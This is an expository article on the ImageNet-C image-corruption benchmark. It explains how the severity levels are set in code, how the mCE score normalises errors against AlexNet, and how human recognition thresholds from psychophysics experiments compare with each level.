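# Corruption severity levels and human recognition thresholds in ImageNet-C

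## What is ImageNet-C, and what would make its severity levels comparable?

ImageNet-C is a benchmark for image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. It consists of ordinary photographs that software has degraded with fog, noise, blur, pixelation and other faults, each at five strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to measure how much accuracy a classifier keeps when picture quality drops.

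Every kind of corruption has severity levels from 1 to 5, but it is an open question whether the same level is about equally hard for a human viewer across corruptions, such as level 3 fog and level 3 pixelation, and whether level 5 is still a fair test. No known study has measured human recognition for every combination of corruption and level, so an answer has to draw on human experiments with some of the corruptions, formulas for image quality, and classifier errors.

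### What the benchmark contains

ImageNet-C is built from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. *Beyond calibration* (2022), which uses ImageNet-C to study how far a classifier's confidence can be trusted, lists the size of the validation set as 50,000 images. Many of the classes are narrow. For instance, a photograph of a dog is usually labeled with a breed.

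Hendrycks and Dietterich put these photographs through 15 corruption types (a corruption type is one kind of image degradation) in four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in pictures taken in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a scatter of wrong-coloured pixels like those that bit errors cause.
- Blur: defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur from a camera rushing toward the object.
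- Weather: snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and brightness, which imitates changes in daylight.
- Digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small patches of the picture.

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types, each with five severity levels. Each combination of type and level is one condition, which gives 75 conditions and, with 50,000 photographs in each, 3.75 million test images. Some papers count 19 types because Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning models without using the test images.

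A severity level is a unitless number that stands for settings in the code, such as the size of a blur kernel or the variance of the noise. The corruption also varies somewhat at random within a condition, so each foggy photograph has different fog. The images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even those in the Gaussian noise set have slight JPEG corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity range as running "from negligible to pulverizing", which raises the question of what a classifier can fairly be expected to recognize at the severe end.

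### How the score works

The classifier receives one corrupted photograph at a time, without the clean original, and must pick one of the 1,000 classes. Its top-1 error is the share of photographs on which its first choice is wrong. Write E(f, c, s) for the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption type c at severity level s. The corruption error is then

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

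and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors:

mCE(f) = [CE(f, Gaussian noise) + … + CE(f, JPEG)] / 15

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, is the baseline here. Papers usually report both scores as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 on everything by definition, and lower scores are better.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say they divide by one old network's errors because corruption types differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, hides an object's class more often than brightness does. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, states more directly that the aim is to make corruption errors comparable across types. So they did not assume that the raw severity levels were equally hard across types. They corrected for the differences afterwards, using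 the old network's errors as a measure of difficulty, which may or may not be a good one.

Dividing by AlexNet's error can hide large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has similar corruption errors on JPEG compression (77) and Gaussian noise (80). AlexNet's average error over the five levels is 60.7% on JPEG compression and 88.6% on Gaussian noise. Multiplying these averages by ResNet-50's corruption errors, as percentages, shows that ResNet-50 gets roughly 47% of the JPEG images and 71% of the noisy ones wrong. It gets 23.9% of clean photographs wrong, so JPEG compression lowers its accuracy by about 23 points and Gaussian noise by about 47.

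Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more.

### Why the label has to survive

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where f is the classifier, x is a clean photograph and y is its label. The corrupted photograph keeps this label. If fog obscures a toucan, the correct answer is still "toucan", and a classifier that answers otherwise is marked wrong even though the toucan may no longer be visible.

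The missing condition is usually called label preservation, the requirement that a changed image still shows what its original label says. In *MNIST-C*, a related benchmark made from handwritten digits, Mu and Gilmer (2019) call it critical that a human would still perceive the same label after corruption, and they chose the strength of each corruption with that in mind. They checked this by looking at the images and report no experiment that counted people's answers. That may well be enough for digits, because there are only ten possible answers and most people know all of them, whereas most people don't know all of ImageNet's dog breeds.

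ImageNet-C leaves mostly implicit the requirement that people can recognize the corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich open by claiming that many corruptions, including snow, blur and pixelation, do not confuse humans, and they cite earlier experiments in which people beat networks on noisy and blurred pictures. They later conclude that supposedly superhuman classifiers are "decidedly subhuman". That conclusion depends on people being able to do the task, but Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test anyone on ImageNet-C. The claim that people can do it is plausible at level 1 but much less secure at level 5, and some users of the benchmark leave level 5 out. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering the internal representations of image models, does so on the ground that the degradation often obscures the object, though this too is a judgment from looking at examples.

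Illegible images also make the score less sensitive to differences between networks. Suppose that, for a hypothetical corruption type, AlexNet errs on 60, 70, 80 and 90% of images at levels 1 to 4, and a better network errs on 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The better network's corruption error over those four levels is 180/300, or 60%. If the images at a fifth level hold no usable information and both networks fail every time, the ratio rises to 280/400, or 70%. The better network's lead over AlexNet shrinks by a quarter, from 40 percentage points to 30, although neither network has changed.

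### Three meanings of "equally severe"

To make severity level 3 mean the same thing for every corruption, one must first decide what should be equal across corruptions. There are at least three candidates, and people switch between them.

Equal visible change means that two corrupted images look equally different from their originals. Researchers can ask viewers to rate the difference or compute it with an image quality metric, a formula or model meant to approximate human judgment of that difference. Equal loss of human accuracy means that people's accuracy at naming the object drops by the same amount. Equal loss of model accuracy means the same for a specified classifier.

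These can come apart completely. Here are three invented conditions, with visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and accuracy losses in percentage points:

| Invented condition | Visible change | Human accuracy lost | Model accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grey haze | 0.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Coarse mosaic | 0.6 | 25 | 40 |
| Faint grain | 0.2 | 2 | 40 |

The haze and the mosaic alter the picture equally, but the mosaic breaks up the outlines that people use to recognize things, while the haze preserves them. The haze and the grain are equally harmless to human recognition, though the haze is obvious and the grain is hardly noticeable. The mosaic and the grain increase the model's error equally, so matching severities by model error would give them the same level, which a human viewer would find absurd.

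Measured data contain the same kinds of mismatch, though less neatly. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to photographs from COCO, another large image collection, and computed the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel-by-pixel difference in decibels. A lower value means a bigger difference. By this measure, brightness changes images more than Gaussian noise at all five levels, from 21.7 against 22.3 dB at level 1 to 9.4 against 10.6 dB at level 5. Yet AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness, with Hendrycks and Dietterich reporting an average error rate of 56.5%, compared with 88.6% on Gaussian noise. Pixelation at level 5 measures 23.5 dB, a smaller pixel difference than brightness produces at level 1, but AlexNet gets 71.8% of pixelated images wrong on average.

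The comparison is rough because the decibels and the errors come from different photographs, and because pixel difference is a poor measure of what people see. A uniformly brighter photograph differs from its original at nearly every pixel but still looks like the same scene. Becker and colleagues argue that one severity number can mean very different amounts of corruption even within a single benchmark. They offer their measurements as descriptions of corruption strength and explicitly say these are not a proxy for how hard recognition has become.

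Fog is a natural example of a corruption that people can see well before it stops them from recognizing objects. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020) noted that ImageNet-C's foggy images are easy to spot even at the lowest severity level, although the objects in them remain recognizable. This is the researchers' own impression of the images, and they call that part of their work inconclusive.

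People and models also differ in which altered images they can recognize. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) show heavily altered photographs of cars that they say people recognize easily but ResNet-50 gets wrong. One of these scores 0.985 on their 0-to-1 scale of visual change. Their rule for testing is that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. Applying this rule requires knowing how much change it takes for human decisions to start to suffer, so they gathered answers from about 2,000 participants.

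Only one of the three meanings, equal loss of human accuracy, bears directly on label preservation. It also takes the most effort to measure. A computer can calculate the other two overnight for all 75 conditions, which is probably why researchers so often use them instead.

### What a recognition threshold is

Measuring human loss calls for a curve. Show people images at many corruption strengths, record the share of correct answers at each strength, and fit a smooth line through the points. Vision scientists call this line the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the standard form:

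psi(x) = g + (1 - g - l)F(x)

Here x is the strength of whatever the experimenter varies, and psi(x) is the expected share of correct answers. F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that is supposed to reflect perception itself. In a typical vision experiment, increasing x makes the task easier, for example by raising the contrast of a faint target, so F rises. Corruptions make the task harder, so F falls from 1 on a clean image toward 0 as the corruption gets stronger.

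The severity level would be a poor choice of x because the steps between levels are uneven in Becker and colleagues' measurements. For elastic transformation, the pixel difference is even larger at level 2 (12.8 dB) than at level 5 (18.2 dB), where a lower decibel value means a larger difference. A physical setting, such as the spread of the noise, works better.

The guess rate g is the accuracy of guessing alone. In a forced-choice task, where the viewer must pick one answer from a fixed list, it is 1 divided by the number of answers. The lapse rate l is the share of trials that people get wrong however easy the image is, because they blinked or hit the wrong key. So the curve runs between g and 1 - l.

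Wichmann and Hill show that ignoring lapses can distort the slope of a fitted curve. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of about 50 trials with a perfect score in the easiest block, then blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong. If the analyst has fixed the lapse rate l at zero, this one error cuts the slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If l is free to take a small value, its fitted value is 0.014 and the slope hardly changes. They cap l at 0.06 and remark that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or may need to be replaced.

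A recognition threshold is the corruption strength at which human accuracy falls to a stated criterion. Wichmann and Hill take the midpoint of F as their default. Setting F(x) = 1/2 gives

psi = g + (1 - g - l)/2 = (1 + g - l)/2

With a lapse rate of 0.02, the accuracy at this midpoint depends heavily on how many answers were on offer:

| Answers on the list | Guess rate | Accuracy at the midpoint of F |
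|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |

Perception is the same in all three rows, but a reader who saw only "74% correct" and "49% correct" would conclude that the first group of viewers had easier pictures.

A threshold set at a fixed percentage correct depends on how many answers viewers can choose from. Suppose F is a logistic curve (a common S-shape) with its midpoint at a corruption strength of 10 and a scale of 2, in arbitrary units. If the threshold is 75% correct, it lies at a strength of 9.8 with two answers, 7.8 with sixteen and 7.6 with a thousand. The threshold drops by about a fifth even though the images and the viewers' eyesight stay the same.

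Published studies use different criteria for the threshold. *ASTEROID*, a tablet test of depth vision with four possible answers and an assumed lapse rate of 0.03, sets its threshold at 75% correct and warns readers to account for that when comparing it with other tests. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans*, a study of hearing, uses the midpoint between the curve's floor and ceiling, which would be 61% on ASTEROID's task. Both choices are reasonable, but a threshold can't be interpreted without its criterion and answer list, and thresholds for two corruption types are comparable only if both match.

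Even then, the formula corrects only for lucky guesses and slips. The calculations above hold F fixed as the list grows from two answers to a thousand, which is a generous assumption because a longer list can require finer distinctions. ImageNet has separate classes for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, and many people cannot tell them apart even in perfect daylight. For those viewers, the ceiling on these classes is well below 98% even without fog, and a little blur may hide the breed while leaving the animal recognizable as a dog.

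## How were the five levels chosen, and what does each do to an image?

Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for choosing the five levels. They say they use levels because corruptions occur at varying intensities. An appendix shows one photograph of a frog under all five levels of impulse noise, and they add that such a wide range makes the test of each corruption type comprehensive. They make the same point with a pixelated fish in the 2018 version. They don't mention a target strength for each level, a tuning procedure or a check with human viewers in either version, or in the README of their code repository, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

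Hendrycks and Dietterich may have looked at the results and picked values that seemed sensible, but this is a guess. If they were aiming for equal classifier error, they missed by a long way, as AlexNet's unequal errors show. The settings are public, and some allow direct comparison between corruption types.

### The settings and the algorithms

In the code, each corruption type is a short function with a list of five settings, and the severity level determines which setting is used. The values below come from YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning package that contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. Colour values run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity).

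| Corruption type | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur | Disc radius, pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Fog | Amount | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog | Smoothness | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Contrast | Share kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Brightness | Amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
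| Pixelation | Scale factor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| JPEG compression | Encoder quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

For contrast, pixelation, JPEG quality and fog smoothness, a lower number means a stronger corruption.

Gaussian noise is the simplest of these corruptions. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The code adds a separate random number to each value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The severity level sets the curve's standard deviation, a measure of its width. This is 0.08 at level 1, or about 20 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and 0.38 at level 5, or about 97 steps. At level 5, the noise pushes about 19% of mid-grey values to 0 or 1.

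Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels in a disc around it. The code gives equal weight to every pixel within the given radius, slightly softens the edge of the disc and blurs each colour separately. A radius of 3 covers 29 pixels and a radius of 10 covers 317.

Fog takes more work, because the code first has to invent a cloud. It does this with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of generating natural-looking random terrain:

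1. Start with a coarse grid of points.
2. Set the middle of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the middle of each side to the average of its four nearest neighbours plus a random offset.
4. Halve the spacing, shrink the offsets and repeat until every pixel has a value.
5. Rescale the map so that the thinnest fog is 0 and the thickest is 1.

The smoothness setting controls how quickly the offsets shrink. At each halving, the code divides their range by the square of the setting, so by 4 at level 1 and by about 2 at level 5. Fog at level 5 therefore has much more fine detail than fog at level 1, which is a smooth haze with large patches.

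The code then mixes the cloud with the photograph:

x' = (x + aF) × m / (m + a)

Here x is the original colour value, F is the fog map at that pixel, a is the amount of fog and m is the brightest value in the photograph. With m = 1 and level 5 fog (a = 3), this becomes x' = x/4 + 3F/4. Any difference between two pixels of the original shrinks to a quarter, and the fog map adds its own pattern of light and dark.

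Pixelation shrinks the photograph and enlarges it again. At level 5, the code averages the 224 × 224 image down to 56 × 56 pixels, then expands each of these into a uniform 4 × 4 block. The enlarged image has 50,176 pixels but only 3,136 blocks, compared with 17,956 blocks (134 × 134) at level 1.

The contrast function moves every colour value toward the photograph's average for that colour, keeping only the share of the difference listed in the table. Brightness splits each colour into hue, saturation and value (the strongest of the red, green and blue components), then adds a constant to the value and caps it at 1. JPEG compression saves the picture at low quality and reopens it.

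### Why the numbers have no common unit

The lists of settings for the five levels follow no common pattern across corruptions. Noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, so level 5 is 4.75 times level 1. Brightness rises by 0.1 at each step. Contrast falls by 0.1 three times and then by 0.05, which halves the remaining contrast. The amount of fog is the same at levels 3 and 4, and only the cloud's texture changes.

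Unlike the corruptions in the table, elastic transformation has settings that don't all move in one direction as the level rises. YAMLE's code distorts the whole picture by moving three reference points at random, by up to 20% of the image's width at level 2 but only 2% at level 5, and separately adds local ripples. Levels 1 and 2 mainly shift and skew the picture, while levels 3 to 5 ripple it with increasing strength. This probably explains why Becker and colleagues found a larger pixel difference at level 2 than at level 5. The levels may still be in order of difficulty for people, since a skewed dog is easy to recognize and ripples break up its outline, but the settings alone aren't enough to confirm this.

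A severity level is therefore only a rank. Level 4 pixelation is coarser than level 3 pixelation, but the numbers don't measure how much coarser, and they can't be used to compare pixelation with fog. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had dropped the contrast factor of 0.05 and added 0.35 near the top of the list, level 5 contrast would keep twice as much of the picture's contrast as it does now, and their description of the levels would still apply.

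A few corruption types affect an image in similar enough ways that their settings in the code can be converted to a shared physical unit. The next table does this for three pairs. For shot noise, the code treats each colour value as an expected number of photons and draws a random count, so the noise depends on brightness. The table gives the noise for a mid-grey value of 0.5. The fog column assumes a photograph whose brightest value is 1.

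| Level | Gaussian noise, standard deviation | Shot noise, standard deviation | Contrast kept under fog | Contrast kept under contrast corruption | Pixels averaged by pixelation | Pixels averaged by defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 40% | 40% | 3 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 33% | 30% | 4 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 29% | 20% | 6 | 113 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 29% | 10% | 11 | 197 |
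| 5 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 25% | 5% | 16 | 317 |

The severity levels for the two kinds of noise correspond closely, and level 3 is about equally severe for both. The levels were either matched deliberately or chosen with good visual judgment.

At level 1, the fog and contrast corruptions leave about the same amount of the original contrast, but at level 5 the contrast corruption leaves only a fifth as much as fog does. Fog also adds a pattern to the image, which could offset some of the difference in difficulty, but the table gives no reason to expect it to offset the difference exactly at every level.

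Pixelation and defocus blur both remove fine detail by averaging neighbouring pixels, but their severity levels don't overlap in how much detail they remove. Defocus blur at level 1, the mildest, averages over 29 pixels, while pixelation at level 5, the strongest, averages over 16. Level 1 defocus blur isn't necessarily harder to see through than level 5 pixelation, though, because pixelation also adds sharp block edges that weren't in the scene.

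Most pairs of corruptions can't be compared in physical terms. Level 3 is a standard deviation of 0.18 for noise and a quality setting of 15 for JPEG compression, and there is no physical conversion between the two. Comparing them requires a measure from outside the code, such as human accuracy.

### One setting, different photographs

The same setting can damage some photographs more than others. Suppose a dark photograph shows a grey object with a value of 0.1 against a grey background of 0.4. Level 4 of the brightness corruption adds 0.4 to both, giving 0.5 and 0.8, and the object stands out as much as before. In a bright photograph with values of 0.6 and 0.9, the same addition raises both to the maximum of 1, so the object and background become the same white. A coloured object would be easier to see because the code doesn't change hue or saturation.

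Noise obscures an object most when it contrasts little with its background. Level 3 noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, which is nearly twice the difference in brightness between a grey cat and a wall 0.1 lighter, but less than a quarter of the difference between a black cat and snow 0.8 lighter.

Fog removes more contrast from dark photographs. The share of contrast that survives is m/(m + a), where m is the brightest value in the picture. At level 5 this is 25% when m is 1 but only 14% when m is 0.5. One bright street lamp in a night scene is enough to raise m to 1, so the whole scene keeps more of its contrast, even though the lamp may have nothing to do with the object.

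Object size matters for every corruption that removes detail. A bird 40 pixels wide keeps less detail under the mildest pixelation than a dog 200 pixels wide keeps under the strongest. Level 1 leaves the bird 24 blocks across, while level 5 leaves the dog 50.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built in random variation to imitate real conditions, and its effect depends on the type of corruption. Gaussian noise consists of 150,528 independent draws per photograph, so the total amount hardly changes between photographs. A fog map has a few large patches, so it matters whether the brightest one falls on the toucan or on the sky behind it. Frost is similar, since the code overlays a randomly chosen part of one of five frost pictures.

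These differences average out over 50,000 photographs, so a classifier's score for a condition is stable. An experiment with people typically uses far fewer photographs, so its result for level 3 fog, for example, depends partly on which photographs and fog patterns the viewers happened to see. A recognition threshold for a corruption type is also an average over photographs whose individual thresholds may differ considerably.

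### When the same level gives a different image

Two researchers can both report results for level 5 and still have used different images. One reason is that one may use the official files, which are stored with light JPEG compression, while the other computes the corruptions in memory. The compression tends to discard fine detail first, and noise consists of fine detail. According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that people use the stored files, because doing so makes evaluation deterministic and consistent.

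The order of operations can matter much more. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and someone has to crop and shrink them to 224 × 224. Suppose a program corrupts a photograph 448 pixels wide and only then shrinks it by half:

- Shrinking averages groups of four pixels, which roughly halves the noise. Level 5 noise (0.38) ends up near level 3 (0.18).
- A defocus disc with a radius of 10 pixels shrinks to a radius of 5, between levels 2 and 3.
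- Level 5 pixelation leaves 112 blocks across, which is exactly level 2.
- Brightness and contrast hardly change.

The mistake would weaken some corruption types by two or three levels and leave others unchanged. It is plausible. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, distributes its own version of ImageNet-C, and the notes for version 3.1.0 list fixes to the "crop/resize ordering" and the file encoding. The notes don't include the earlier order or how much the images changed.

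Other re-implementations differ in the image sizes they accept. The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python software, has at least two packages of the corruption functions. One, *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, expects an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Another, imagecorruptions, accepts images of any size and shape, and its developers also rewrote the motion blur. When the input size can vary, the same severity level can affect images differently. YAMLE, for instance, uses the same blur and pixelation settings for any image wider than 64 pixels. The level 5 defocus disc is 21 pixels across, which is 9% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but 2% of a 1,000-pixel one. The larger photograph therefore gets a much milder blur relative to the objects in it, but the same loss of contrast.

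For frosted glass blur, the older code, which YAMLE keeps as a comment, goes through the pixels one at a time and replaces each with a random neighbour, so a colour that has already moved can move again. YAMLE's faster version moves all the colours at once, so none moves more than one jump per pass. This may well make the blur weaker at the same level, but the list at the top of the file doesn't mention the change. YAMLE's frost function includes settings for ImageNet-sized images but stops with an error when given one.

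The small-image versions of the benchmark deliberately use different severity settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C from photographs 32 pixels wide and Tiny ImageNet-C from photographs 64 pixels wide. In YAMLE's copy, Gaussian noise for 32-pixel images runs from 0.04 to 0.10, so its level 5 falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. JPEG quality runs from 80 to 40, so the strongest compression of a small image is milder than the weakest compression in ImageNet-C. Contrast at level 5 is 0.15, between levels 3 and 4 of ImageNet-C.

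A milder setting doesn't necessarily make an image easier to recognize. Level 5 pixelation of a 32-pixel image uses a scale factor of 0.65, which is milder than level 1 on ImageNet-C, but it leaves only 20 blocks across the image, compared with 56 at level 5 on ImageNet-C. Severity levels therefore can't carry over from one benchmark to the other. Classifier results don't seem to either, since Hendrycks and Dietterich report in the 2018 version that robustness on corrupted 32-pixel images does not predict robustness on larger ones.

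## How fast does human recognition fall as a corruption grows stronger?

People name objects almost as well in mildly corrupted images as in clean ones, but past a certain corruption strength their accuracy falls until they are only guessing. Laboratory studies have established where accuracy falls fairly well for noise and roughly for contrast, and have plotted the fall for blur. These studies used their own images and settings, so their corruption strengths need converting before comparison with ImageNet-C's severity levels.

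### The curve for noise

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) measured the clearest of these curves in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. Observers saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise meant to cut short their processing of the image. They had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 entry-level categories, the everyday names people first give an object, such as "dog" rather than a breed. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

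For the noise experiment, the researchers turned ImageNet photographs grey and cut their contrast to 30%. They then added a random number between -w and w to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The contrast cut leaves room for the noise, so no pixel goes past black or white until w exceeds 0.35. Five observers each judged 160 photographs at each of eight noise widths, from 0 to 0.9, and three neural networks of the time took the same test. Here are the results at four of the eight widths, as percentages correct:

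| Noise width w | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5 | 89.9 | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| 0.1 | 75.1 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.35 | 45.6 | chance | chance | chance |
| 0.6 | 16.8 | chance | chance | chance |

Human accuracy falls by about 5 points over the first 0.1 of noise width, by 30 over the next 0.25, and by another 29 over the 0.25 after that. This plateau and fall is typical of a psychometric function, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the same S-shape in another of their experiments.

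Noise has to grow sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6, to lower human accuracy from 75% to 17%, which is still well above chance. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise grows only 4.75-fold from level 1 to level 5. Five levels with that spacing could not cover the full decline, from where human accuracy starts to drop to where it reaches chance, whatever noise level they started at.

To find the strength at which accuracy reaches 50%, Geirhos and colleagues drew a straight line between the two nearest measured points. If accuracy is a1 at strength s1 and a2 at strength s2, then

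s50 = s1 + (s2 - s1) × (a1 - 50) / (a1 - a2)

For noise, the strengths on either side of the 50% accuracy point are w = 0.2 and w = 0.35. If accuracy at w = 0.2 is anywhere between 60 and 75%, the 50% point falls between 0.30 and 0.33, so about 0.3 is a safe estimate.

This point differs from the midpoint of the underlying curve F in the psychometric function. The observers' accuracy had a ceiling of 80.5%, because the pictures were faded before noise was added, and a floor of 6.25%. The midpoint between these is 43%, which the observers reached at a noise width of about 0.37. The choice of criterion alone therefore changes the threshold by about a fifth.

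Five observers is a small sample, although 800 answers per noise strength keep the sampling error below two percentage points. The sample's makeup is a bigger concern than its size, because all five were students at one university, aged 20 to 28, and one was an author of the paper. Geirhos and colleagues also suspect that they somewhat underestimated human performance, because they shuffled all the noise strengths together and observers tend to do better when each strength is shown in its own block.

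### Converting the noise to ImageNet-C's levels

Uniform noise between -w and w has a standard deviation of w/√3. If recognition depends on the noise relative to the picture's contrast, dividing that standard deviation by 0.3 corrects for the reduced contrast and gives the equivalent noise on an ordinary photograph.

On this conversion, a width of 0.1 becomes a standard deviation of 0.19, close to ImageNet-C's level 3 (0.18), and level 5 (0.38) corresponds to a width of about 0.2. Human accuracy would fall to 50% at a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, well beyond level 5. So people under these viewing conditions would lose around 5 points of accuracy at level 3 and still name more than half the objects at level 5.

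This is an inference from a crude conversion. Noise on a full-contrast photograph pushes many pixels to pure black or white, which probably makes the picture harder to recognize. ImageNet-C also adds separate noise to red, green and blue, which partly cancels out in overall brightness and probably makes the picture easier to recognize.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, found a similar pattern using a very different experiment. They asked 15 online workers to tell apart ten breeds of dog. The workers first studied 25 clean examples of each breed, could look at them again while answering, and had no time limit. Dodge and Karam excluded one worker who got 8% of the clean test images right. The average score on clean images was 92.9%.

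The noise in this experiment had standard deviations from 40 to 200, apparently on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Dodge and Karam chose such a high maximum because people in their preliminary tests still classified images accurately at 100. Dodge and Karam don't say how accurately, and their viewers had help that an ordinary viewer lacks. Level 5 Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 97 on the same scale. If people can tell dog breeds apart at that strength, they can presumably also tell apart more easily distinguished categories, such as dogs and trucks.

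### Contrast

The contrast experiment is easier to compare with ImageNet-C because both reduce every difference in brightness to a set fraction of the original. Geirhos and colleagues faded each image toward middle grey, whereas ImageNet-C fades it toward the image's own average, so the two versions differ mainly in overall brightness. The observers saw images at contrasts of 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1%.

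On losslessly stored images, people scored a little over 90% at full contrast and fell to chance at 1%. The researchers illustrate the 50% point with sample pictures, but their other results place it between 5% and 30% contrast for JPEG files. In an earlier run with JPEG versions of the same photographs, people scored 86.6% at full contrast, 47.6% at one lower contrast and 20.8% at another. Since people are guessing at 1% contrast, the 20.8% must come from a contrast of at least 3%, and the 47.6% from at least 5%, which puts the 50% point above 5%. The upper limit comes from the noise experiment, where people scored 80.5% at 30% contrast with no noise added.

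That last figure roughly indicates where the fall begins. People's recognition dropped about 6 points between full contrast and 30% contrast, if results from two sessions can be compared.

ImageNet-C's images are stored as JPEGs, and its contrast corruption keeps 30% of the original contrast at level 2 and 5% at level 5. These data suggest that people would do slightly worse at level 2 and be right less than half the time at level 5. The noise data suggest that they would be right more than half the time on level 5 Gaussian noise. If both conversions to ImageNet-C levels hold, level 5 contrast is harder for people than level 5 Gaussian noise.

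The gap could be small. When three of the observers repeated the contrast experiment with lossless files, their accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points on average, mostly at low contrast, so JPEG compression caused part of the difficulty. Compression may well affect ImageNet-C's images less than it affected those in the experiment, depending on how strongly each set was compressed.

### Scrambled pictures

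The researchers also tested eidolons, images in which software has moved edges and details slightly out of place. The closest ImageNet-C corruptions are elastic transformation and frosted glass blur, though the resemblance is loose. A setting called reach controls the strength of the distortion, and the researchers doubled it at each step from 1 to 128. A second setting, coherence, controls how much local structure remains when the overall arrangement breaks up.

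At full coherence, people were 75.3% correct at a reach of 8, while the three networks averaged 38.3%. The reach at which human accuracy falls to 50% is therefore above 8. Accuracy was lower at lower coherence, so even within this one corruption type, reach alone does not determine how hard an image is for people to recognize.

Most people have probably never seen an eidolon. Geirhos and colleagues use this to answer the objection that people cope with corruptions only because they have looked through rain and fog all their lives.

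The strengths from these experiments, in the units of each study, are:

| Corruption in the experiment | Nearest ImageNet-C type | Where accuracy starts to drop | Where accuracy reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise on faded grey images, width w | Gaussian noise | About 0.1 | About 0.3 |
| Contrast kept, JPEG files | Contrast | About 30% | Between 5 and 30% |
| Eidolon reach, full coherence | Elastic transformation, frosted glass blur | By 8 | Above 8 |

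### Blur

The effect of blur on recognition is harder to determine. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the earlier work to twelve corruption types and 82,880 trials, with three to six observers per experiment and the same 16 answer choices. In the blur experiment, six observers viewed images 224 pixels wide. The blur was Gaussian, which means that each pixel was replaced by an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation ranged from 0 to 40 pixels, with intermediate levels including 1, 3, 7, 10 and 15.

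People beat all three networks on blurred images by a wide margin. The paper plots the human results as a curve but doesn't list the values, so it gives no exact 50% point.

Dodge and Karam also plotted human accuracy for Gaussian blur, at standard deviations from 2 to 10 pixels. ImageNet-C's defocus blur averages over a disc instead. A disc of radius R spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of R/2, so ImageNet-C's five levels correspond to standard deviations of roughly 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pixels. If the images are about the same size, the strongest level is about half of Dodge and Karam's maximum and an eighth of the maximum in the 2018 human experiment.

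Dodge and Karam's curves differ from ordinary psychometric functions because the researchers assumed some correct answers instead of testing for them. They showed each photograph first at its strongest corruption. If the worker named the breed correctly, they assumed the worker would also succeed at every milder strength and did not show the photograph again. If the worker failed, they showed it again later with less corruption.

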